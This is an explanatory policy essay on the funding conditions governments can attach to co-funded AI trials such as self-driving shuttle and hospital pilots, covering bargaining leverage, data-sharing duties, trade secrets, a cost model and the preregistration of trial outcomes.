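# What governments should require when they co-fund company-run AI trials

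## What is a co-funded AI trial, and what can the funder bargain with?

In a co-funded AI trial, a company runs or helps to run an AI system in a real setting for a limited time, and a government pays part of the cost, in money or in kind. The setting may be a public road, a hospital or a public computing centre. In California, the Contra Costa Transportation Authority, a county body east of San Francisco, won $7.5 million from the federal government for three pilots of automated vehicles. According to its *Automated Driving Systems*, the authority runs one pilot with the company Beep, carrying residents of an over-55 community around a one-mile loop, and planned another with the company May Mobility for patients of the county hospital. In Britain, companies can apply for the money themselves. Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, offered up to £15 million through *CAM Pathfinder*,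 a competition for trials of self-driving services in which a business may lead a team.

Governments co-fund AI trials to get things that companies might not supply unprompted. In *Automated Driving System Demonstration Grants* (2018), a call for bids worth up to $60 million, the U.S. Department of Transportation sought data for future safety rules and projects that industry had too little incentive to take on alone, such as access for people with disabilities. The company wants help paying for the trial and a public customer it can point to when selling to others. The government can therefore bargain for funding conditions, which are obligations that the recipient accepts in return for public support, beyond what the law requires of everyone. For example, a company might agree to hand over its mileage logs.

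Four other arrangements resemble a co-funded trial. In ordinary procurement, a government buys a product for its own use, as when a hospital pays for software that flags fractures on X-rays. A research grant pays for knowledge and need not involve any service to the public. For example, a science agency might fund a university laboratory to study why image-recognition systems fail in fog. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product against the rules under supervision, usually without funding. Britain's medicines regulator runs one for medical AI called AI Airlock. A testing permit only gives permission, like the one a company needs from California's Department of Motor Vehicles before it tests self-driving cars on the state's roads.

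One project can combine several of these. Innovate UK, for instance, does not fund trials that lack the necessary permits on their start date. A trial can also count as co-funded without a cash grant. The Australian state of Victoria awards grants to transport technology companies only occasionally, and the kind of support in its partnerships varies by project, according to Transport Victoria's *Grants, partnerships and trials*.

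### What governments put in

Leverage is what a funder can obtain because the company wants something the funder controls, such as money, site access, data or computing power. It depends largely on where else the company could get what it wants.

| Contribution | Could the company get it elsewhere? | Resulting leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Yes, from investors, lenders or its own revenue | High with a small firm that cannot raise money, low with a rich one |
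| Road access | Ordinary roads, yes: a permit is enough, and other regions compete for trials. A bus lane or hospital forecourt has one owner | Low on ordinary roads, high on reserved ones |
| Hospital access | Sometimes, from private hospitals or health systems abroad | High where one public service treats most patients |
| Patient or traffic data | In part, from private hospitals, data brokers or the company's own vehicles | High for linked records that cover a whole population |
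| Computing time | Yes, from commercial cloud providers at market prices | High with universities and start-ups, low with firms that own data centres |
| Land | Usually, though sites with a large power connection are scarce | High until the company has its site, much lower afterwards |
| Loan guarantees | Rarely on the same terms | High where lenders would otherwise refuse or charge far more |

Cash is the funder's most visible contribution, but it is often weak leverage with a large company. Innovate UK covers up to 70% of a small firm's eligible costs for industrial research, but at most 25% of a large firm's costs for development work close to market. A large firm on the lower rate may not think the grant is worth sharing its logs for.

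Innovate UK requires applicants to explain what they would do without a grant. This tests additionality, the extent to which public money makes something happen that would not otherwise have happened. The answer helps the funder judge its bargaining power as well as value for money, because a company that would run the trial anyway loses little by refusing the funder's conditions. But the answer also counts towards the applicant's score, so applicants have reason to exaggerate their need. Where the need is real, a demanding condition can stop the trial from going ahead, because the company has no other way to pay for it.

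Competition among applicants also gives the funder bargaining power. Innovate UK told applicants to expect roughly a 40% chance of success. In SMART, a US programme of transport technology grants, the transport department received 1,073 applications in three years and had announced awards for 135 projects by September 2025, according to Safe Home Alabama (2026), a road-safety site that summarised a federal audit. With about eight applications for every award, a funder can turn to other applicants if one rejects its terms.

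### One trial from call to final report

Ohio's rural self-driving project went through every stage of a grant. The US transport department published the call for bids on 21 December 2018 and gave applicants three months to apply. Most of the conditions date from this call. It set minimum requirements, including data sharing in near real time, and the scoring penalized bidders who withheld data as confidential business information (information a company asks a government to withhold because competitors could profit from it). Applicants also had to list in their bids any standard terms they wanted to avoid, so the department could learn of objections while it still had other bidders to choose from.

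Security Magazine's *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Announces Automated Driving System Demonstration Grant Winners* (2019) reports that the transport secretary, Elaine Chao, announced eight winning projects in seven states in September 2019. DriveOhio, a division of the state transport department, was to receive $7.5 million from the U.S. Department of Transportation. Before approving a selected bid, the federal department could still negotiate an agreement specific to the project, add special conditions after assessing the applicant's risks, and walk away if the talks failed. This stage can last a long time. HigherGov's *CA-2021-007* (2021), a database entry for the Contra Costa grant, dates that award to March 2021, about eighteen months after the announcement.

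Recipients owed the department a data management plan within 60 days of the agreement and an evaluation plan within 90, followed by quarterly progress reports and a yearly budget review. Each plan gives the funder a chance to define general promises, such as which sensor records count as "relevant" data. The yearly review mattered more than the other deadlines because recipients could not begin the work they proposed in it without a federal official's written approval.

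Payment also gives the funder some control, depending on the method. Under milestone payments, the funder pays when it accepts a result. The American programme instead reimbursed costs, and its call set due dates for reports and data but did not tie a particular payment to any of them. The final evaluation report was due 90 days before the end of the grant, when a recipient would normally still have costs to claim. A funder can also keep back part of the grant or reclaim it, through the holdback and clawback clauses covered in a later section.

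American funders may soon lose one way of tying payments to milestones. A fixed-amount award pays an agreed sum whatever the actual costs, so it is easy to attach to milestones. The Office of Management and Budget's *Post Federal Award Requirements* (2024) lets a federal grant recipient pass on up to $500,000 in this form if the agency approves. In May 2026 the office, which sets grant policy for the White House, proposed to prohibit fixed-amount awards as part of a wider rewrite of the grant rules. Congress then barred it from finalising the rewrite on or before 11 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not yet decided whether to extend that block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned…* (2026).

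EASE Logistics, the trucking company that would carry freight in Ohio's automated lorries, joined the project only in 2022, according to its own account in *EASE partners with DriveOhio and ODOT to deploy automated trucks on rural…* (2023). The draft of DriveOhio's *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) is dated June 2024, five and a half years after the call. The whole project cost $13.4 million, according to TRC Inc., a vehicle-testing organisation that took part, so the federal grant covered a little over half.

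### Why the funder's position weakens after the award

The funder has more bargaining power before the award, while it can still choose among bidders. Afterward it has one partner and has usually announced the trial publicly, so it is expected to deliver. The economist Oliver Williamson called this shift from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation". Adding a condition after the award requires the recipient's consent, and the recipient can object that its price didn't include the extra work. Threatening to stop paying also becomes less effective as the trial proceeds, because the funder would lose the results it has been paying for.

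Formal powers do little to change this. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, American agencies could at first end a grant unilaterally only when the recipient broke its terms. Since 2020, federal guidance has also let them end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". This power is broad but poorly suited to obtaining a missing dataset, because a cancelled trial produces no further data.

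Settling everything early is difficult because the funder knows least at that stage. It may not know which records the vehicles keep, or which of them an analyst would need. The American call dealt with this by asking for a draft data plan in the bid and a fuller one 60 days after the award took effect. But this leaves the details, where a company is most likely to resist, to be discussed after the competition is over. A funder can reduce this problem by fixing the minimum in the call (what data, who may see it, by when) and leaving only formats and procedures for later. The yearly approval of work also helps because it restores some of the funder's power to refuse.

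### When the grant goes to a public body

Often the funder does not bargain with the company, although everything above assumes that it does. In the American call, private companies could take part only as subrecipients or subcontractors of a state, city, transit agency, public university or similar body. SMART works in a similar way, and its recipients include state, city and tribal governments, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress. In these cases, a funding condition binds the company that does the work only if the public body that receives the grant passes it on, a step called flow-down.

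Under Office of Management and Budget rules, the federal agency has no direct legal relationship with the subrecipients or contractors below its grantee. The grantee decides which of the two a company is. A subrecipient carries out part of the funded programme. *Requirements for pass-through entities*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the regulations), requires the subrecipient's agreement to contain the terms and conditions of the federal award. It also requires the grantee to review the subrecipient's reports, see that it corrects serious problems and "consider" enforcement if it fails to comply. A contractor sells goods or services. Typical signs are that it offers the same thing to many buyers in a competitive market, and that the agreement does not subject it to the programme's requirements.

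A company that sells the same shuttle service to a dozen cities looks a lot like a contractor. The grantee must classify the company by the substance of their relationship, not by the label it prefers. The grantee can still write data and safety duties into an ordinary purchase contract, but then someone has to think to include them and the company has to agree.

The wording of the original call can affect which companies its terms cover. The transport department told grantees to apply its buy-American rule to "all tiers of subawards and subcontracts", but to include its public-access terms for research data in "any sub-awards or other related funding agreements". A company working under a plain purchase contract could argue that the second wording does not cover it. A funder that wants both requirements to apply to such companies should use the first wording for both.

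Flow-down also delays bargaining with the company until the public body is in a weaker position. Under its grant, the Contra Costa Transportation Authority promised to share data from its pilots with the federal department. The federal transit agency's fact sheet on the project (FTA, 2021) listed partners including Verizon, Intel and Amazon Web Services, but neither Beep nor May Mobility. A public body in that position has promised data that a company will hold, before that company has joined the project. It must also spend the grant before a deadline and may have few suppliers to choose from, so the company now has much of the leverage.

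Funders have two partial remedies. They can require the grantee to get the company's written acceptance of the data terms before any vehicle runs, no matter when the company joins. They can also require the grantee to get their approval for subawards and contracts. A U.S. Department of Transportation grant agreement for road-safety work unrelated to AI contains such an approval clause, though it exempts grantees whose purchasing systems the government has already accepted.

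Direct funding avoids part of the problem. Every partner in an Innovate UK application, including the companies, has to accept the terms and conditions. The terms may not cover subcontractors or partners that claim no money, and a technology supplier may be either.

### Four tests of leverage

A funder may have strong leverage and get little from it. For each obligation, the case studies in later sections therefore examine whether the funder wrote it into the terms, whether the recipient delivered, whether the funder used what it received, and whether the funder enforced it when the recipient fell short.

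To pass the written test, a requirement must appear in binding text. A minister's announcement that a trial "will share data" does not pass, and neither does a clause that binds a city but not the company holding the records. The delivery test depends on what the funder received. The Highland County Press reported that the Ohio project collected nearly 60 terabytes of data in a little under a year, but that figure does not show how much the federal department obtained or in what condition.

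Funders can easily overlook whether they use a trial's results, because any failure to do so is their own. In Ohio, students at Youngstown State University analysed the moments when the automated system switched off, as part of a year-long course, but TRC Inc. reports that the project drew no cause-and-effect conclusions from those data. This was a modest use compared with the department's stated aim of informing safety rules. The audit of SMART raised a similar concern about a whole programme, and recommended that the transport department develop and carry out a plan for learning lessons from the projects.

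A funder can enforce a promise only after a recipient breaks it. If every recipient complied, we can't know from the record whether the funder would have acted, so the case counts as untested. Evidence of enforcement is a payment the funder withheld, a correction it demanded and got, or a grant it ended. A waiver matters as much as a penalty, because the next applicant can learn from it which conditions the funder is prepared to drop.

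## Should public funding carry obligations beyond the law?

A company that obeys the law and runs the trial it promised can reasonably say it has earned its grant. The three main arguments for asking more of it are that companies share too little of what they learn from trials, that people near a trial bear risks they never accepted, and that taxpayers who share the risk of failure should also share the return. These arguments support different obligations, so a funder needs to know which it is relying on.

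### What counts as a condition

The economists Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, count a requirement as a condition only if it goes beyond the subsidised activity. A government that subsidises exports attaches a condition only if it also asks the exporter for something else, such as training more workers. In a shuttle trial, the grant pays for running the shuttle, so a requirement to hand over crash records is a condition.

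Their taxonomy sorts conditions by four questions, which apply to AI trials as well.

| Question | Example from industrial policy | Possible equivalent in an AI trial |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviour does the condition target: access to the product, the direction of the firm's work, profit-sharing or reinvestment? | AstraZeneca agreed to supply its Covid-19 vaccine without profit during the pandemic | A firm offers its scan-reading software at a capped price to the hospital that hosted the pilot |
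| Are the terms fixed or negotiable? | KfW, Germany's state development bank, set fixed energy standards for the buildings it financed | The call for bids fixes which records the firm must supply, and the parties agree on file formats later |
| How do the two sides share risks and rewards? | Israeli firms pay royalties on state-funded research only once they make a profit | A firm repays part of its grant if it sells the service to other cities |
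| Can the funder measure and monitor compliance? | Scottish offshore wind developers lose their final lease if they spend less than 25% of what they promised on their supply chains | The firm reports its mileage each month, and the funder checks the figures against vehicle logs |

Mazzucato and Rodrik chose their cases to show how varied conditions are, not to measure their effects. Their list of targeted behaviours also does not include disclosure, which is central to AI trials.

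*Regulating via Conditionality* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2025) classifies conditions on public funding by how governments write them. A hard-coded condition names a specific result that officials can check, such as an export quota. A soft-coded condition changes how a firm makes decisions, works with others or discloses information, without fixing the result in advance. During the pandemic, for instance, Canada required large companies that took emergency finance to keep disclosing their greenhouse gas emissions.

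In a self-driving trial, a duty to deliver monthly mileage figures would be hard-coded, while a duty to answer the funder's reasonable requests for safety records would be soft-coded. A soft-coded duty suits a funder that does not yet know which records it will need, but it is harder to enforce because the two sides can disagree about what it covers.

Mazzucato and Rodrik propose two tests of whether a condition succeeded. The narrow test is additionality, or whether the condition led the firm to do something it would not otherwise have done. The wider test is whether the public benefit was worth the cost. In a co-funded trial, the funder has to assess additionality separately for the grant and for each condition. A grant may make a trial possible while its conditions change nothing, as when a firm promises to publish safety reports that it already publishes. Or a firm that would have run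 the trial without the grant may release data only because the grant agreement requires it.

### Companies share too little of what they learn

The argument about knowledge starts from the premise that using a trial's findings does not use them up. If a shuttle misjudges a cyclist at a junction, every other developer could test its software against the same scene, and the city could redesign the junction. The second premise is that the company cannot charge all these people for the lesson, so it gains more by keeping it from competitors. If both premises hold, companies will share less than would be best for everyone, and a funder can do some good by requiring disclosure as a condition of a grant.

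Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Trial data meet only the first criterion, because a company can keep them secret. Companies may therefore run too few trials, and they may also reveal too little about the ones they run. An unconditional grant can correct the first problem but not the second.

In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found signs of the second shortage when they interviewed twelve people who work with self-driving safety data, each at a different organisation. All of them saw benefits in sharing, and some said it was wasteful for hundreds of companies to send test cars around the same streets to collect the same data. But they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and none reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles.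 The researchers recruited this small group through their own professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence of why companies are reluctant to share than of how widespread that reluctance is.

Public filings suggest that the reluctance extends well beyond twelve people. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) compared the reporting rules for self-driving tests in four places. Singapore requires a data recorder that stores information in a government-approved format. Sweden lets applicants propose their own reporting arrangements and gives them a year to report an incident. California requires an account of each "disengagement", when the automated system switches off or the safety driver takes over, but sets no standard for the description. Many of Waymo's entries referred to "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances". Massachusetts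 received similarly vague reports. A funder that wants useful data should therefore expect to specify what companies must report.

One weakness in the argument is that compulsory sharing can reduce the incentive to collect data. Sandhaus and colleagues found that crash datasets take a lot of money and expertise to prepare, and they suggest offsetting that cost. A grant can cover it directly if the funder accepts data preparation as an eligible expense.

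The case for sharing knowledge supports releasing incident descriptions and overall results much more clearly than it supports releasing code. Other developers can learn that a junction is dangerous without seeing the software that failed there. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) recommends a principle of "public money, public AI", under which publicly funded research would release its data, code, models and documentation. That may suit a university project that the state pays for in full, but in a co-funded trial the company may be paying half the cost or more.

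Timing also matters, because a company has the most reason to suppress a result once it knows the result is bad. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which deals mainly with AI projects in the Global South, advises funders to make publication a contractual obligation before any findings exist.

### Bystanders bear risks they did not accept

Goedicke and colleagues argue from research ethics that companies owe something to the people around their test vehicles. Their reasoning has four steps:

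1. Testing a self-driving car on a public road is research, and it exposes people nearby to risk.
2. Those people have not agreed to take part, and the company cannot realistically ask each of them.
3. When researchers cannot obtain individual consent, they must protect people in other ways.
4. Sharing data is one of those ways.

The third step has a precedent in emergency medicine. An ambulance crew cannot ask an unconscious patient to join a study of a new device. American rules let an ethics board approve such a study on conditions that include consulting the community beforehand and publishing the results.

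The paper's fourth step relies on the Belmont Report, the statement of principles behind American rules on human research. Under those principles, researchers should respect people's choices, minimise harm and distribute burdens fairly. Shared data would give the authorities that approve tests on the public's behalf the facts they need to decide. It would save other companies from repeating a dangerous situation to learn the same lesson. It would also bring some of the safety benefits sooner to people who, for now, mostly bear the risk.

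The authors therefore propose that a company share more data the more useful the data are to the public, a standard they call proportional information disclosure. In normal driving, the company would share basic information about traffic and road conditions in close to real time. After a disengagement, it would share enough for other companies to reconstruct the scene. After a collision, it would share as much as possible. They suggest a deadline of one to two weeks for both kinds of incident.

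The reasoning is strongest where bystanders have no choice, as on a road. In a hospital pilot, staff can often ask patients for consent, and a grant of computing time may put no bystanders at risk. Data sharing is also incomplete compensation, because it helps road users in general, perhaps in another city, but not the pedestrian whom a test vehicle injures. The authors themselves call it an imperfect substitute for consent.

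A larger difficulty is that a pedestrian faces the same danger from a privately funded test car, so the argument by itself supports a rule for every company that tests on public roads. But if the trial would not have happened without the grant, the funder helped to create the risk and shares responsibility for it.

In the United States, federal funding may also change a trial's legal obligations. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research, covers studies that participating agencies conduct or fund. Goedicke and colleagues use it only as a source of ethical norms, because most self-driving tests receive no federal money. A federally co-funded trial does, and the U.S. Department of Transportation is among the agencies that apply the rule. It is unclear whether a passing pedestrian counts as a "human subject".

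### Taxpayers who share the risk should share the return

When a government funds uncertain projects, some fail and it loses its money. If the successful ones pay nothing back, the public bears part of the losses while the owners keep the profits. Mazzucato and Rodrik conclude that a state that covers some of the losses should also share in the gains.

A company might object that royalties would charge it twice, because governments already collect their share through tax. An outside evaluation of KfW's building programmes estimated that the German state recovered about four euros for every euro it put in, through taxes, social contributions and lower spending on unemployment. But companies that never took a grant pay the same taxes, so tax is not a return on the grant in particular. A firm that tests in one country may also earn its profits in another.

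Governments rarely take a direct share of the returns. Israel's royalties are one exception in the taxonomy. The American CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, is another. It requires companies that receive $150 million or more to share profits above an agreed threshold (Mazzucato, 2024, *Policy with a Purpose*). Royalties cost a firm nothing if its product fails, so they need not deter small companies.

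This approach suits AI trials poorly. A self-driving company's eventual profits depend on years of work in many cities, and nobody could say how much of that profit came from a single £4 million trial. Governments can also misjudge what their contribution is worth. Scotland capped the price of its offshore wind leases and, by some estimates Venugopalan cites, gave up most of the revenue it could have raised.

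A return in kind is often more practical than cash, as when Congress gave railroads land in return for cheaper government transport. In an AI trial, the equivalent might be a lower price for the hospital that hosted the pilot. Knowledge can also be a return. Mazzucato and Rodrik count benefits that spill over to others as a return to society, provided intellectual property rights are not too strong or too broad. The taxpayer argument therefore often leads to the same obligation as the argument about knowledge, but it also covers trials whose findings would interest only the funder.

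### Why not regulate everyone instead?

If protecting pedestrians requires a trained safety driver in a self-driving car, it requires one whether or not the company took a grant. A rule that appears only in grant agreements does not protect people in tests without grants, and it burdens the companies that chose to work with the government. Some critics also think agencies overstep their authority when they attach requirements that the legislature never enacted. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of AI in American grants, reports that defenders of the practice say legislatures delegate this power for good reason.

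This objection is convincing for basic safety. The law should set the minimum for everyone, and a funder should not present compliance with it as a concession by the company. But this does not rule out conditions on grants. Regulators often lack the evidence to write a good rule, and trials can supply it. A contract can also be tailored to a particular site in ways a national rule cannot, for example by banning a shuttle from a school entrance at certain hours.

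Without a funding condition, there is often no rule at all. Bateyko and Levy examined 40,514 notices of American federal grants from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine set criteria or conditions specific to AI. One of these, a 2018 call for tools to combat human trafficking, required recipients to deliver their prototypes for outside auditing. The data exclude defence and intelligence agencies and lack notices from two of the largest research funders, and AI may have been too minor a part of some grants to need special terms. Even so, very few of the grants set such terms, and central policy did not fill the gap. A 2025 White House memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it and to assess its effects, but does not apply to grants.

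Public housing shows what can happen without such terms. In 2023, the US housing department gave local housing officials money for measures against crime, including security cameras. Some used the cameras with facial recognition to track their tenants. When members of Congress asked the department to intervene, it replied that the officials had broken no rules. It banned automated surveillance in later grants, but the ban did not apply to cameras it had already paid for.

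Bulfone and colleagues see funding conditions as a form of regulation, and as one of the few tools left to governments that are weaker than the companies they deal with. This suggests that, for AI trials, legislation can set the safety minimum while grant conditions require evidence, disclosure and precautions at the funded site. Where no law exists yet, a funder still has reason to set safety terms, because the vehicles might not be on the road without its money.

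### Do conditions expose trade secrets?

Goedicke and colleagues admit that companies would lose some competitive advantage by disclosing data, but they expect the loss to be small. They say the data they want are peripheral and contain no details of a company's algorithms. The people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed disagree. In their experience, a crash dataset reveals what a company has learned about improving its system.

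Both views can be right, because they concern different data. A description of the scene, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a parked van at dusk, with speeds and positions, reveals little about the software, while a curated dataset with the company's own labels and selections reveals much more. Sandhaus and colleagues propose shared virtual platforms that would reproduce dangerous road scenarios without exposing the models that companies use to handle them. The next section covers how funders should handle claims of confidentiality.

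The legal objections are weaker than the commercial one, at least in the United States. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property, so a company might claim that compulsory disclosure takes its property without compensation. Goedicke and colleagues reply that courts weigh the economic harm to the company, what it could have expected and the purpose of the rule. They think all three favour the government, since carmakers work in a heavily regulated industry and have long had to report crashes.

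A company might also argue that the government cannot make a benefit conditional on giving up a constitutional right. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies disclose their ingredients. But the Supreme Court was more favourable to disclosure of pesticide data, where companies needed approval to sell a hazardous product and the disclosure concerned the hazard. The paper groups self-driving data with pesticide data.

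Their analysis concerns disclosure as a condition of permission to test. Disclosure as a condition of a grant should be easier to defend, because a company can refuse the money and still test. It would be easier still to defend if the funder asked only for data from the trial it is paying for.

### Delay and paperwork

The best evidence that conditions can slow projects comes from the European Union's Important Projects of Common European Interest, a scheme that lets member states subsidise strategic industries such as batteries and microchips. It has allocated over €37 billion since 2018. Schmitz's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* reports that approval has often taken four to five years and that fourteen of the 27 member states have never taken part.

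Much of the delay comes from proving that the subsidy is necessary. Firms must document their funding gaps and expected returns, because EU law normally forbids such aid. Germany responded by letting firms start at their own risk before approval. But a firm that can start without aid has trouble showing that it needs aid, which undermines the necessity test. A duty to hand over crash records avoids this problem, since the company can begin work first and report later. Schmitz recommends moving more of the control to after work begins, through milestones and evaluation after the event.

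Paperwork also favours firms with staff to handle it. Schmitz finds that the European process selects for administrative capacity more than for strategic value. Bateyko and Levy recount that witnesses told the US Congress that certifying compliance can delay or exclude applicants. Part of the reason is that a fixed reporting cost takes a larger share of a smaller grant. If reporting costs £200,000 whatever the size of the trial, it uses 5% of a £4 million grant and 40% of a £500,000 one.

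Funders can reduce this bias by paying for the reporting, supplying standard forms and asking less of trials that could do less harm. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* similarly proposes that funders require more independent evaluation of systems with more power over people, and include its cost in the project budget. Independent evaluation is done by people the company neither employs nor selects. Including the cost helps small firms only if the funder adds money for it, because otherwise they still pay for the evaluation out of a fixed grant.

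### How much can a funder ask for?

Conditions can also drive away the firms a government most wants. The European scheme often requires innovation beyond the global state of the art. Schmitz points out that the chipmaker TSMC would have strategic reasons not to build a more advanced factory in Europe than it has in Taiwan, so the rule can exclude one of the industry's most capable firms. Governments can reduce this risk by fixing the goal and leaving the method open. The full version of Mazzucato's essay (IMF, 2024) gives the example of a government requiring net-zero buildings without choosing between timber and low-carbon concrete. A funder of AI trials could likewise require a record of every collision without prescribing the sensors.

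Even well-designed conditions cost something, and a simple model shows how much cost a firm will accept. Suppose a trial costs the firm *c* and is worth *v* to it, counting future sales, know-how and publicity. The funder offers a grant *g* with conditions that cost the firm *k*.

If the firm accepts, its net gain is *v* − *c* + *g* − *k*. If it refuses, it can run the trial alone and gain *v* − *c*, or drop the trial and gain nothing, and it will choose the better of the two. It therefore accepts when *v* − *c* + *g* − *k* is at least max(0, *v* − *c*), which simplifies to:

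*k* ≤ *g* − max(0, *c* − *v*)

The last term is the firm's shortfall, the part of the cost that its own benefits do not cover. The grant must fill the shortfall first, and only the remainder can compensate the firm for conditions. Take a trial that costs £8 million and a grant of £4 million:

| Value of the trial to the firm | Without the grant | Most that conditions can cost | The same, if the funder also controls the only suitable site |
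|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | No trial | £1 million | £1 million |
| £9 million | The trial goes ahead | £4 million | £5 million |

If a trial costs £8 million and the government offers a £4 million grant, a firm that values the trial at £5 million needs £3 million of the grant to break even, so it would accept conditions costing up to £1 million. A firm that values the trial at £9 million has no shortfall and would accept conditions costing up to the full £4 million. The government therefore has the most leverage over firms that would run the trial without a subsidy.

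The funder's control of the site changes the result only for the firm with the higher value, because the other firm could not have run the trial profitably alone. Without the funder's permission, the higher-value firm would lose the £1 million it could have made by running the trial alone. It is willing to give up that £1 million as well as the grant to get permission, so its limit rises to £5 million.

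A small company that values the trial at £9 million but cannot raise £8 million is in a similar position to a firm without a site. It cannot run the trial unless the grant lets it raise the rest of the money, so it too may accept conditions worth up to £5 million. Cash can therefore give a funder strong leverage over a small firm that lacks finance. A firm that needs the grant because the trial is not worth its cost has little to give in return.

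In the model, the terms a funder should set depend partly on additionality, meaning whether the trial needs the grant to go ahead. When the trial is worth £9 million to the firm, it would happen anyway, so the public gets only the conditions for its £4 million. If those conditions are worth less than £4 million to the public, the funder should not award the grant. When the trial is worth £5 million to the firm, the funder can ask for less because the grant also gets the public the trial itself.

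British evidence suggests that large firms are often in the first position. Mazzucato and Rodrik summarise a study by Criscuolo and others of Regional Selective Assistance, which gave grants to firms in poorer areas. EU rule changes altered which areas qualified for higher subsidies, so the researchers could separate the effect of the money from other causes. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10%. The effect was concentrated in smaller firms, while larger ones took the money without changing much. The study measured jobs, so it is only indirect evidence about AI trials, but it gives funders a reason to ask more of large recipients.

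In practice, the funder does not know *v*, and applicants have reason to understate it. If the funder sets conditions costing every firm £2 million, the firm that needs the grant refuses, while the firm that would have gone ahead anyway accepts. Offering a choice of packages would not reveal which firm is which, because both would prefer the package that left them more money after meeting the conditions. The funder therefore has to rely on outside evidence, such as whether the company has already announced the trial to its investors.

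The cost of conditions is also uncertain and depends partly on the firm's honesty. A dishonest firm that does not expect the funder to enforce a condition can treat its cost as close to zero. Strict terms with weak enforcement may therefore deter careful firms and attract those that do not intend to comply. Some conditions, however, benefit the firm enough to cover their cost. A good independent evaluation, for example, may help it sell its product to other hospitals.

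The formula gives the most that a firm would accept. The funder may obtain less, depending on how many rivals want the grant and whether the two sides settle the terms before the award. The formula also leaves out offers from elsewhere. Suppose another region has an equally good site and offers £3 million with no conditions. The firm that values the trial at £9 million could now gain £4 million by running the trial there, so the most it will accept at home falls from £5 million to £1 million.

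Goedicke and colleagues warn that multinational companies may shop for the jurisdiction that demands the least data. Bulfone and colleagues describe the same pressure in industrial policy, where governments competing for mobile companies have offered larger subsidies on weaker terms. They identify China in the 2000s as an exception, because it obtained local production and technology transfer from foreign companies by controlling access to a market they could not find elsewhere. A national health service with linked records for a whole population may have something comparable to offer. A city competing for a shuttle trial usually does not, and it would gain more if a national funder put the same minimum terms in every grant than if it bargained alone.

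## What information should a funded company have to share?

A national funder that wants the same minimum terms in every grant has to decide what information to require and who may see it. The public needs to know what a company set out to test and what the results were. The funder, safety regulators and approved researchers need much more, including records of single incidents that may contain trade secrets or show identifiable people. Those records suit controlled access, which lets approved analysts study sensitive data without making the data public. Having two levels of access also makes it easier to reach agreement, because a company that would never publish a video of its shuttle narrowly missing a cyclist may let a crash investigator watch it.

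### What the public should see

A funded company should first publish its plan for the trial. In medicine, researchers register a trial by entering it in a public database before it begins, along with its primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Collett's *Clinical trials regulations* sets out the rules that Britain introduced for medicines trials on 28 April 2026. Sponsors must register a trial before the first participant consents, or within 90 days of approval if that comes sooner, and must publish a summary of results in the same registry within 12 months of the trial's end. The Health Research Authority's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* notes that neither step was a legal requirement before.

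Before carrying its first passenger, a shuttle company could likewise register its route, planned mileage, software version and primary measure, such as how often the safety driver takes over per thousand miles. Software changes more often than a drug does, so the company should be able to amend its entry, provided the register dates each change and keeps the original visible.

Fixing the measure of success in advance matters because a trial produces many figures, and some can look good by chance. Suppose a company tracks twenty unrelated measures, its system improves none of them, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a company that chose its measure afterwards could usually report a success that its system didn't cause.

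Drug trials suggest that this happens in practice. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

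Every registered trial was also recent, so another change around 2000, such as a shortage of effective new heart drugs, could explain part of the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one such change, a shift to tougher comparison treatments, because the share of trials using placebos barely changed. Their most persuasive finding is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome, so almost half could have reported a success if they had been free to choose their primary outcome afterward.

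Company money makes the problem worse. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Unpublished results explained an important part of the gap, and the paper concludes that registering trials in advance may help close it. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found that among drug trials not registered in advance, the number of results jumps just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Selective reporting, unlike chance, would produce such a jump.

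AI companies face a similar choice of measures. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, voluntarily publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers. In June 2025 it narrowed the comparisons on its website to crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Its argument that these outcomes measure safety most directly is reasonable, and it still offers figures on minor collisions for download. But when a company changes its measures after seeing the data, outsiders have trouble telling whether it had a good reason or wanted better-looking results. Recording the measures in a register before the trial would remove that doubt.

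Registration achieves little, however, if nobody compares the results with the plan. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 89 reviews, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies reported a primary outcome that differed from the registered one. Some researchers openly explained the change and some had registered late, so the figure overstates how often outcomes were secretly switched. Journals have struggled to prevent these discrepancies. In one experiment, editors sent peer reviewers the registration details, but the discrepancies did not fall. A funder is better placed than a reviewer because it can refuse to accept the final report until the company explains each difference.

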